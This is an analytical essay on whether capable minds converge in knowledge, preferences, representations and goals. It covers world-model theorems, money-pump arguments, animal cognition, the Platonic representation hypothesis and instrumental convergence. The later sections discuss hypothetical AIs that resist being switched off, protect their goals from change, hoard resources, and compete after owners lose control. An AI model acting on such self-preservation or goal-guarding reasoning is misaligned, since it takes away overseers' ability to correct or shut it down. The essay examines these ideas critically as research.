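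Cifuentes also covers worlds that the agent can't fully observe, but this extension is rather strange. Even if all states look alike, an agent can reach the goals in the proof by choosing well at the start and then moving at random until it has made enough attempts, though it may not know that it has succeeded. Cifuentes admits that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that it does fail if the goals concern only what the agent can observe.

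A more general worry is that the goals in the proof are close to exam questions about p, so an agent that does well on them unsurprisingly knows p. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this dependence on the test explicit and requires good performance only on average. Suppose one bet wins 80% of the time and another wins 20%. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability w wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, which is a fraction 0.75w below the best possible 0.8. An agent whose shortfall is at most 3% therefore picks the worse bet at most 4% of the time.

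This limits what the agent can forget and still bet well. Suppose two histories lead to situations that look identical but call for opposite bets. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories will bet the same way after both, and after at least one of them it will be wrong half the time or more.

According to Nayebi's results, tasks that fall into separate blocks also favour separate modules, and conditions that switch between regimes favour an internal variable that tracks the current regime. Nayebi compares such variables to basic functions of emotion. But no theorem of this type can show that an agent must draw a distinction that its tasks never test.

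An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes to the world itself than to reach many goals in a fixed world. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Richens and Tom Everitt that any agent that performs well under a range of interventions must have learned an approximate *causal* model. Transition probabilities alone may not show which of two features of a state causes the other.

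None of these proofs shows that the agent uses its model to plan. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain the same information and pass the same tests. Such a table would be impractical because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. Real agents therefore probably store their knowledge more compactly, but that conclusion depends on limits on memory and computation that the theorem doesn't include.

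### Money pumps

Competence may also require consistent preferences. The usual argument, called the "coherence argument", is that a competent agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility, because otherwise it is liable to choose dominated strategies. Maximising expected utility means giving each outcome a number, weighting the number by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none.

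The simplest example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar for each improvement. It starts with A and pays a dollar to swap it for C. It pays another dollar to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is three dollars poorer, and a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent has no money left.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson counts a series of trades as a sign of irrationality only if the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which choices it would face. Without that knowledge, the agent might have lost money only because it was badly informed.

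The pump also works only if the agent cares about the goods and the money but not about the trading. An agent that enjoyed switching from an apple to a paperclip to a baseball hat and back to the apple would be paying for something it wanted. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the related point that coherence arguments need a further assumption, such as a money-like resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake.

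Selection against cyclic preferences also depends on how often they cause losses. A trading program with a cycle among common goods would soon go bankrupt, but one with a cycle among three goods that nobody ever offers it would lose nothing, so selection would not remove the cycle.

### Agents that cannot rank everything

The money pump is a reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but maximising expected utility requires more. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the theorems people usually cite don't establish what the coherence argument needs. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, but not that an agent that violates an axiom will lose anything.

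The most disputed axiom is completeness, which requires an agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between a job as a lawyer and a job as a musician. If they were exactly indifferent, cutting the lawyer's pay by $1,000 would make them prefer the musician's job. But they may still have no preference after the cut, which would mean their preferences are incomplete.

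Such a person also seems open to a money pump. They could swap the lawyer's job for the musician's, then swap the musician's job for the same lawyer's job at lower pay. They would have no objection to either swap, but they would end up with a worse deal than they started with.

Thornley replies that you can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. After giving up the well-paid lawyer's job, the person refuses the badly paid version and remains a musician. This rule never requires them to act against a preference.

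The philosopher Ryan Doody disagrees in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, arguing that incomplete preferences do leave agents open to money pumps. Doody adds that any plausible decision theory for such agents either sometimes requires them to prefer one option to another that never does worse, or violates transitivity. Transitivity is the rule that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z, and violating it again leaves agents open to money pumps.

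Thornley's reply seems strong enough for predicting what selection will produce. Selection removes agents that lose resources, and an agent can avoid this particular loss by remembering what it has turned down, whether or not philosophers find its decision theory plausible. After the first swap, the agent does act as if it ranked the musician's job at least as high as the well-paid lawyer's job, but an outsider could not have predicted beforehand which job it would end up with.

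Wentworth also thinks that the existing coherence theorems assume too much. When agents have internal states, he expects a weaker result, in which an agent resembles a committee whose members each have their own utility function. The committee rejects an outcome if another would be better for one member and no worse for the rest, but many outcomes can pass this test.

We may also learn little about an agent's knowledge from the fact that it acts as if it maximised expected utility. Richens and colleagues point out that one can sometimes assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

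### What competence leaves open

Even the ban on cycles removes most conceivable patterns of preference. Manheim counts the ways an agent could prefer one good to the other in every pair. With k goods there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs and so 2^(k(k − 1)/2) patterns, but only k! of them (k × (k − 1) × … × 1) put the goods in a consistent order. The share of patterns that are consistent is 75% for three goods (six out of eight), 37.5% for four, and about one in ten million for ten.

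Manheim warns that this result depends on the choice of space. If the space contained only consistent orderings, every agent in it would be rational. So the count doesn't show that inconsistent minds will be common.

By this count, requiring consistent preferences among ten goods removes about 23 bits, but it doesn't help predict which good an agent likes best. Each good comes first in exactly a tenth of the remaining orderings, as one would expect without the requirement.

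The world-model theorem is similar, because the agent in it receives its goal from outside. The same transition probabilities can guide a robot whose goal is to open a door and one whose goal is to shut it. If anything, an accurate model makes it easier for an agent to pursue a new goal competently, since it can plan for that goal without relearning how the world works.

An agent's goals affect how much it has to know. A mind that cared only about the next moment could pursue its goal optimally without a world model, and a mind with one simple task might need to know very little. The theorems therefore apply to minds that are good at long and varied tasks. Even a paperclip maker faces such tasks if it has to build factories and deal with other agents, and it then needs much the same knowledge as an agent that wants to cure diseases.

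## Do minds that arise separately come out alike?

Besides proving what capable minds must share, researchers can check whether minds that arose separately turned out alike. If they did, future minds may share the same features. Biologists can compare animals whose ancestors diverged hundreds of millions of years ago, and computer scientists can compare neural networks that different teams trained in different ways.

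### Crows, apes and octopuses

Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of similar traits in different lineages, such as the wings of birds and bats. In *Life's Solution* (2003), the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected many cases and concluded that evolution keeps arriving at the same few workable solutions, and that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable. Stephen Jay Gould had argued the opposite in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He thought that if the history of life started again, small early accidents would lead to quite different animals, almost certainly without minds like ours.

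Crows and apes are a favourite example of convergence in cognition. Their last common ancestor lived roughly 300 million years ago. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago. Both do this without the six-layered cortex found in the mammalian forebrain. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued in *The Mentality of Crows* (2004) that the crow family and the apes separately evolved the same mental tool kit, which includes causal reasoning and planning.

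Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are a more distant comparison, because their lineage split from that of the vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. The common ancestor probably had a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms. Octopuses can learn to open jars, and cuttlefish will pass up a poor meal if a better one is coming.

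The philosopher Russell Powell takes a position between Gould and Conway Morris in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He points out that many cases of convergence are less independent than they look, because the lineages inherited the same developmental machinery. For example, octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens that projects an image onto a retina, but related control genes help build both. Powell nevertheless thinks minds of a basic kind are a repeatable outcome. Vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders) separately evolved image-forming eyes and brains that can use them to track objects in space. He is much more doubtful about the abilities behind human technology, especially the cumulative culture that only one lineage has taken very far, in which each generation builds on what the last one learned.

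Three lineages are a small sample, and all three evolved on the same planet from a common ancestor that probably had neurons. Their history is therefore some evidence of how often animals with neurons evolve complex brains, but almost none of how often life evolves neurons. Crows and apes both started with a vertebrate brain, so they are better evidence about vertebrates than about minds in general.

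The lineages that did not evolve complex brains are also evidence. Zoologists recognise more than 30 animal phyla, the main divisions of the animal kingdom, and Powell's three groups each belong to a different one. If each phylum were an independent trial, complex brains would have evolved in about one trial in ten. But the first animals to take up a way of life may have kept others out of it. In that case the trials weren't independent, and the true rate could be higher.

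Human-level intelligence is an even harder case. Anyone who asks how often it evolves must belong to a lineage in which it did, whether it arises on most planets with animals or on one in a billion. Our own case is therefore very weak evidence about the rate.

### How selection can multiply kinds of mind

We should expect selection to produce divergence as well as convergence, since different niches favour different designs. Sloman suggests that insects, for example, may have purely reactive control systems, which respond as soon as something triggers them and can't compare possible actions first. This inflexibility does no harm if the system suits its niche. He adds that organisms are part of one another's environment, so when one species changes, the niches of others change too.

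Selection can also maintain several designs at once. Suppose a lake has enough food for 100 fish at the surface and 100 at the bottom, and that a fish good at finding one kind of food is bad at finding the other. If 150 fish feed at the surface and 50 at the bottom, each surface feeder gets two-thirds of a ration and each bottom feeder gets two. Bottom feeders then leave more offspring until the numbers are equal. Because each design does better when it is rare, neither drives out the other, however long selection continues.

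Minds may also differ because they started from different places. The Technium's *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences* describes minds as climbing a rugged landscape, where height represents how well a mind suits its conditions. A mind that becomes perfectly suited to its surroundings can get stuck on a peak, because every path to a higher one leads downhill first. Two lineages under the same pressures could therefore end up on different peaks. This is an argument from analogy, and the essay acknowledges that nobody yet knows how rugged the landscape is.

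In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) begin to map the space of possible minds. One of their three maps covers cells, slime moulds and other systems without brains, another covers animals, swarms and machines, and the third covers pairings of humans with AI. In all three, the known systems form clusters separated by large empty regions.

Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity but low agency on the map of animals and machines. Solé and colleagues define agency as how much a system's own choices affect its continued existence. An animal that stops looking for food dies, whereas an engineer can pause, copy or restart a program regardless of how it behaves. By this definition, a program that had to pay for its own computing time would gain agency without any change to its code. The gap between animals and machines may therefore reflect how people run their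 machines more than what kinds of mind are possible.

Solé and colleagues attribute the empty regions to historical accident, physical constraints and the limits of design. They don't take emptiness to mean impossibility. On their third map, for example, the region for rich, sustained conversation between humans and complex machines was largely empty until large language models filled it. They placed the systems relative to one another by judgement, without a measured scale, so the size of a gap means little.

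### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Neural networks are easier to study than animals because researchers can train many of them and look inside. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs each network represents similarly. Comparing the lists number by number is useless because the numbers in different networks have no common meaning.

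Huh, Cheung and colleagues started the current debate with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Their main measure compares two networks by listing each picture's ten nearest neighbours according to each network. If three pictures are on both lists, the score is 0.3. The alignment of the two networks is the average score over all the pictures. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model the pictures and the language model the captions.

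Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly, while weak models differed from one another in many ways. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more aligned with vision models. But the highest alignment score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

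They suggest three reasons for convergence:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.
- Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
- Training favours simple solutions, and more strongly in larger networks.

The argument from many tasks needs an extra step, because adding tasks can rule out designs without making the remaining ones more alike. Only experiments, or a theorem that covers the case, can show whether the remaining designs do become more alike.

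Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Certain learning methods make the similarity of two inputs equal, up to a constant, to the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as chance would predict, so do their pictures and their descriptions. A network trained with these methods only on pictures and one trained only on descriptions will therefore both learn a similarity of log 4 for the pair.

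Real pictures and texts don't match one to one. Many captions suit the same photograph, and nobody can photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues give. They accept that two networks can't form the same representation from different information, and they found that more detailed captions raised alignment.

### What survived the tests of 2026

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures give higher scores to wider networks, which represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even when the networks have nothing in common. They also found that researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well by luck.

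Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, repeating the comparison many times, and counting only alignment above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

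*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes two differences, whether a measure is local or global and whether it uses relations or distances. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. If each picture were a town, the measure would join all the towns with the shortest possible total length of road. Two models are alike if their roads join the same pairs of towns, however long the roads are. With the same kind of correction for chance, the roads became more alike as models became more capable, just as the neighbours did.

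The trend weakened as You and colleagues required closer agreement on distances, but their requirements were strict. Under their formula, a 1% difference in a distance removes almost two-thirds of the credit for a shared neighbour at the middle of the three settings they highlight, and practically all of it at the strictest. Distances could therefore roughly agree and still fail the test.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism, that Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. In such a small set, a car's nearest neighbours may be any other vehicles, because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two results don't match even though each is sensible.

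When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but the two lists of ten hardly ever share an item. Enlarging the set doesn't remove agreement in general, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language also held steady when the lists always covered the nearest 1% of the set, whatever its size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so on this account the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is agreement about broad categories.

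To test whether the captions left out too much, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, and alignment stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250. They also checked whether stronger language models are still becoming more aligned with vision models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models no longer followed the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported, though the trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain language prediction. They compared all these models with a single family of vision models, so better vision models might restore the trend.

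Researchers still differ widely on how strong the evidence for convergence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it overwhelming, while *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) concludes only that some kind of convergence can sometimes be found in models trained for similar tasks. The second description fits better when vision networks are compared with language networks, which share broad categories but so far show little sign of coming to share the finer detail.

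### Shared data or a shared world?

Even real convergence between neural networks may come from overlapping training data rather than the structure of the world. Many language models learn from the same copies of the web, so they may be alike partly because they share data, much as related animals can be alike because they share an ancestor.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether shared data and tasks make networks more alike by training pairs of small networks and controlling what each pair shared. In one set of experiments, they varied how many training examples the networks had in common. In another, both networks saw identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but one could learn to name the shapes and the other the digits. Sharing more data and having more closely matched tasks each generally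 made the networks more alike. The link with similarity was strongest when data and task overlap increased together.

These experiments show that both causes operate, but we can't infer from them how much each contributes to the similarity between today's large models, because the networks were small and the two in each pair had the same architecture. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes fully independent training data as unattainable at the scale of current models, and describes how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure as an open question.

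Comparing vision with language helps because pictures and text overlap much less directly than two collections of text do. In one of the more persuasive results, Huh and colleagues derived similarities between colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and compared them with similarities from language models trained on text. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours. It is hard to see how copied data could explain this. But people chose what to photograph and what to write about, so pictures and texts may be alike partly because of those choices, and not only because they depict the same world.

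The clearest sign of common training comes from questions with no correct answer. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) gave creative tasks to many language models and to people. As Li and colleagues report, the models' answers covered a much narrower range than the human ones. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. Most of the answers described time as a river, and most of the rest described it as a weaver.

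No fact about time makes "river" the correct metaphor. A network that had learned the structure of the world perfectly would still have thousands of metaphors to choose from. So these answers must be alike mainly for other reasons, such as the same human texts, similar training methods, or companies tuning their models to please the same sort of customer. A developer with different data and different customers might get quite different answers, even if the models knew the same physics.

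The word "Platonic" has also drawn philosophical objections. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions the step from similar representations to a single underlying reality, since networks could also agree because they learned the same spurious correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that there is shared structure but finds the further claim unclear, because a probability distribution over events is not a representation and so can't be what representations converge to. This matters less for forecasting, because two networks are just as predictable whether they share an error or a truth, at least until one of them learns from different data.

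### Representations, abilities and goals

Nearly all the measurements of neural networks above concern representations, and minds with similar abilities need not have similar representations. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their representations didn't match. The same may be true of crows and apes, which solve similar problems with differently organised brains. The animal evidence is mostly about abilities. It supports convergence on broad abilities, such as tracking objects and learning from experience, better than convergence on anything specifically human.

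There is less evidence about networks that act. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied convergence in vision and language but have hardly explored it in models that predict the effects of actions. Huh and colleagues found no comparable convergence in robotics. They also expect their argument to fail for narrow systems, which can use shortcuts that don't help with other tasks.

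Minds with the same knowledge can have opposite goals, and animals with similar abilities can want different things. An octopus and a crow may both solve a puzzle to get food, but most octopuses live alone and die soon after breeding, whereas many crows keep a mate for years. Their shared goals, such as finding food and avoiding injury, come from natural selection and perhaps partly from their common ancestor. Neither source need apply to a machine whose designers choose its objective.

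In the experiment with shapes and digits, networks with different tasks developed less similar representations. We can use such differences to infer a network's goals only if its task is narrow enough to noticeably affect those representations. A language model learns to predict what all sorts of people will write, including thieves and detectives, so it needs some representation of what each of them wants. If another model represents thieves and detectives in the same way, we can't infer from this which of their goals, if any, either model would pursue.

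## Would survival decide what lasting minds want?

Even if lasting minds share much of their knowledge, they may have different goals. They might still act alike because some means, such as staying in existence, help with almost any goal, so minds that want very different things may all choose them. Selection could also make the surviving minds act alike, if minds that neglect those means disappear.

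An intelligent machine could work out that it should protect itself, even if it had no competitors. Selection can also produce self-protection when competitors or hazards eliminate the minds that lack it, and the survivors need not understand why they survived. Beetles, for example, flee from birds without having concluded that survival is useful.

### Different goals, the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

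Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. According to the thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources.

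A machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. It will also calculate more if it still has that goal next year, so it has a reason to protect the goal from change. Faster algorithms and more computers help too. Even a modest goal can lead a machine to seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again to be more certain, then build better instruments and count again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the machine has no reason to stop if it has no better use for the resources.

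Bostrom gives several exceptions to the thesis. An agent that cares only about the present moment has no reason to be around later. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Competition also complicates the thesis, because an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything worth having.

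The apparent conflict over survival between *The Basic AI Drives* and *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) is mostly a matter of wording. The 2016 paper attributes a desire to keep existing only to entities embedded in evolutionary processes, and treats it as a mistake to expect that desire in every intelligent system. Bostrom agrees that a designed agent may not value its survival as an end in itself, but he expects it to protect itself anyway, as people file tax returns without any drive to do so.

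### A formal test with random desires

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown, and represents how well each possible world would satisfy her with a number. Gallow treats these numbers as random draws, specifies a decision, and asks which act a perfectly rational Sia would probably choose.

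No act is the rational choice for every Sia. Gallow proves that if two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. For example, if Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her mind or hoarding resources would delay the milk. These cases don't refute the thesis, because it is about what is likely.

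When Gallow turned to probabilities, he found three biases. Simple examples give an idea of why each might arise.

- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia can secure any one of three outcomes, or enter a lottery among them. The lottery's expected value is an average of the three values, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. Whatever Sia wants, the lottery never beats her best certain option.
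- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose she will choose between two outcomes tomorrow. If she keeps her desires, she will pick the one she prefers today. If random new desires replace them, she has only an even chance of picking it.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose the left door leads to one outcome and the right door leads to a choice between two others. With random desires, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, so she has a two-in-three chance of preferring the right door. If the right door offered 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99%.

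Of the biases Gallow found, only an agent's bias towards keeping its desires is on Bostrom's list. He found no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. He concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would by default bring about an existential catastrophe.

Gallow's third bias will often favour survival, because a machine that no longer exists has no choices. But surviving longer doesn't always bring more choices. Sia might have to decide between a century in a sealed room with one button and a single day with a hundred buttons. Wanting more choices is also different from wanting power over people. Gallow points out that more options take longer to consider and may make others resentful, although some writers define power as having more options.

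He also distinguishes two things people often confuse, whether something would be useful to an agent and whether it would be worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet most don't try to become billionaires, because the attempt would require too much sacrifice and would probably fail. Similarly, resources could be useful to Sia without being worth the trouble of getting. Gallow argues that we can't conclude the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, and we have assumed that we don't know what Sia wants.

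This is a useful correction, but random desires are an odd starting point. A random assignment of numbers to worlds has no tendency to rate a world with two million paperclips above a world with one million. People mostly give machines more orderly goals. "Make as much profit as you can" and "find as many new medicines as you can" are different goals, but more resources help with both. For goals of this kind, Bostrom's thesis is much better supported than Gallow's model suggests. It is less well supported for small tasks with a deadline, such as fetching the milk. How strongly minds converge on the same means therefore depends on which goals they start with. Gallow adds that it also depends on which decisions they face, and he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those decisions.

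### Deviations as handicaps

Selection could make lasting minds act alike even if reasoning doesn't. One of Gallow's examples is a Sia whose only desire is to destroy herself. She could exist, and it would be rational for her to destroy herself, but she won't be among the minds that last.

Tim Tyler, in *Handicapped Superintelligence*, argues that selection also works against less obviously suicidal goals. Tyler and others have called the widely useful means "universal instrumental values". He thinks organisms behave as though they served a goal he calls God's utility function, which he describes in terms of the entropy (roughly, disorder) they generate. He argues that almost any deviation from this goal is likely to be a competitive weakness. His example is an AI that people have built to depend on humans. Humans are poorly suited to space travel, so an AI that insists on keeping them around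 may stay on one planet, where a large meteorite could destroy it. He compares this attachment to Superman's concern for humans, which an enemy uses against Superman.

Tyler accepts that a single power in charge of everything might keep an arbitrary goal for a long time, but he worries that it may one day meet aliens with fewer handicaps.

Anthony Berglas (2014) went further in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. He argued that an agent has only one ultimate goal, to exist, and that everything else it seems to want serves that goal or will eventually vanish. On this view, an apple tree makes apples because people look after trees that do, and a paperclip-making AI makes paperclips because its owners would otherwise switch it off.

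Suppose the owners lose control and several such AIs are left to compete. By accident, one loses the goal of making paperclips and keeps only the goal of existing. It no longer uses resources on paperclips, so it gets better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since the pencil may stay up for a while but never rebalances itself once it falls.

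The arithmetic supports Berglas if making paperclips slows growth noticeably, because even a small lasting advantage in growth lets a rare lineage overtake a common one. But there are problems with the accident.

If an AI protects itself *in order to* make paperclips, then removing the paperclip goal also removes its reason to protect itself. The machine would then do nothing in particular and pose little threat to its rivals. Berglas's argument needs an AI that already has some tendency to survive that doesn't depend on its other goals. A mind that learned to protect itself as a habit could easily have one, and a commenter on his post suggested reading "goal" in the loose sense in which genes have the goal of making copies. But then the claim is much more about how lasting minds behave than about what they want.

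Another commenter objected that the original AIs would guard their goals and destroy deviant AIs while the deviants were still weak, because that leads to more paperclips in the long run. Some commenters thought guarding would be a disadvantage, because AIs whose values could drift would adapt better and win. But one of them said that an AI's values will change until they happen to become values that the AI guards. Drift could then stop at any well-guarded goal, so many different goals may be stable. Berglas replied that only the goal of existing would be stable, since natural selection would maintain it.

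Animals are some evidence against him. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has given them many separate desires, such as for food, warmth, sex or company, rather than a single overriding desire to exist or reproduce. These desires led to reproduction often enough in the conditions where the animals evolved. Humans can even use contraception to satisfy the desire for sex without reproducing. Selection on behaviour, at least at the speed of biological evolution, seems to allow a great variety of desires.

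### When the means become the ends

The philosopher Nick Land, by contrast, thinks selection leads agents to value self-preservation, resource acquisition and the other drives as ends in themselves, rather than just as tools for some unrelated final goal. Pleasure in sex and sweet food began as a means of reproduction, and people now want it for its own sake. Intelligence improves every other means, so Land expects it to become the highest end.

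Land also argues that thinking happens only if something drives it, and infers that nobody can devote a powerful intellect to a fixed outside purpose. He cites the late appearance of large brains in the history of life as a sign that a mind is hard to keep enslaved to genes. This is weak evidence, because large brains use a lot of energy, which may have outweighed their benefits for most animals. The inference also doesn't fully follow, because the motive that drives an agent to think can be a desire for something other than thinking, such as more paperclips.

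*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by a writer who uses the name lumpenspace, defends Land's position. The writer accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make a mind kind. But among minds that arise, last, improve themselves and compete in rich environments, lumpenspace expects an advantage for goals that directly favour intelligence, more options and a better understanding of the world.

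The main argument is that a "dumb goal", such as making paperclips, takes extra compute to pursue. To conquer the world to make paperclips, an AI has to learn physics, economics and strategy, as any rival would. But it also has to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent while its whole picture of reality changes, keep caring about paperclips after discovering that an accident of training made it care, and refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. Meanwhile, it has to fight rivals that want capability for its own sake and don't have to work out how everything relates to paperclips.

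The essay also cites human history as evidence. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and with enough intelligence that urge became a wish to map the cosmos. The desire for status somehow produced rockets and mathematics. So lumpenspace expects goals to broaden as minds become more capable.

Human goals broadened in many directions, which looks more like multiplying than converging. The essay's own examples include monasteries, concern for animals, and people who ruin their lives over chess. Few of the people involved want intelligence above everything else.

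### The patient paperclip maker

Whether a final goal is a handicap depends on when an agent has to spend resources on it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future of AI, made this point in 2012, two years before Berglas's post. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising the universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed if they wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

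In the meantime, the Eudaimonians have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. A self-copying space probe already needs an enormous store of knowledge, so the instructions might enlarge its memory by only one part in a billion. Memory is a small part of the probe's mass, so its speed might fall by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance events, such as meteorite collisions, would matter far more.

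The same reasoning applies to Berglas's paperclip makers. Suppose resources grow by 10% per period if an agent reinvests everything, and compare three agents that start out equal:

| Agent | Growth per period | Size after 500 periods, relative to the pure survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Pure survivor, with no other goal | 10% | 1 |
| Impatient paperclip maker, which spends a tenth of each gain on paperclips | 9% | about 1/96 |
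| Patient paperclip maker, which spends a billionth of each gain on storing its goal | 9.99999999% | smaller by about one part in 22 million |

Berglas is right about the impatient agent. But the patient agent has almost kept up with the pure survivor, and it can now turn everything it owns into paperclips. The pure survivor would need more than seven billion periods to become twice as large as the patient agent.

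This argument depends mainly on four assumptions. The first is that the race ends, or is at least limited, because with unlimited time and room even the smallest difference in growth would decide the outcome. Shulman thinks physics sets a limit, since the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. The second is that an agent can keep what it has after it stops competing. If attackers can easily take a galaxy from anyone who spends part of it on happiness or paperclips, it may never be safe to stop. Tyler's aliens raise the same problem, because nobody can be sure that the last rival has gone.

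The goal must also last until the end. Animals would struggle to keep a goal unchanged over so many generations, but computers can compare several copies of the same data and correct any that differ. If a given bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in each of three copies, the chance that it is wrong in two or more is about three in a trillion. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that waiting could work but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

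Finally, the goal must be one that the agent can postpone. In the example above, a paperclip forgone now becomes 1.1 paperclips next period. If the agent values next period's paperclips less than about 91% as much as today's, it will prefer to make paperclips now, and it will then fall behind. A commenter on Berglas's post noticed that this can favour either side, since a patient paperclip maker would tend to beat an AI that wanted power immediately. Even a patient agent can't postpone some goals. If it wants to keep particular people alive, for example, it has to feed them this year.

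Selection may strongly favour patience and goals that an agent can postpone, but hardly affect what those goals are. While the race lasted, patient agents with different goals would look much alike, since they would all be expanding and defending themselves. An observer who concluded from this that they wanted only to survive would be badly wrong about what they would do once the race ended.

### How large is the compute penalty?

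Shulman's reply covers the resources needed to make paperclips and to store the instruction to make them, but not the translation problem in lumpenspace's essay. Error correction can preserve the word "paperclip" perfectly, yet a successor with a new understanding of physics might still have to work out what the word refers to.

For a patient agent, this work seems small during the race. Nearly all its decisions are about how to get more resources, and it can make them without thinking about paperclips. It mainly has to make sure that each successor inherits and understands the goal. That could still be a lot of work if successors are much cleverer than their designers and hard to check. The essay doesn't estimate how much this would slow growth. Slowing growth by 1% would eliminate the paperclip makers fairly quickly, whereas slowing it by one part in ten billion would hardly matter in any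 contest that ends.

A goal of maximising intelligence would also need translation. The AI would have to decide what counts as intelligence, keep the idea coherent as its understanding changed, and check that its successors meant the same thing by it. This is not obviously easier than doing the same for a goal of making paperclips.

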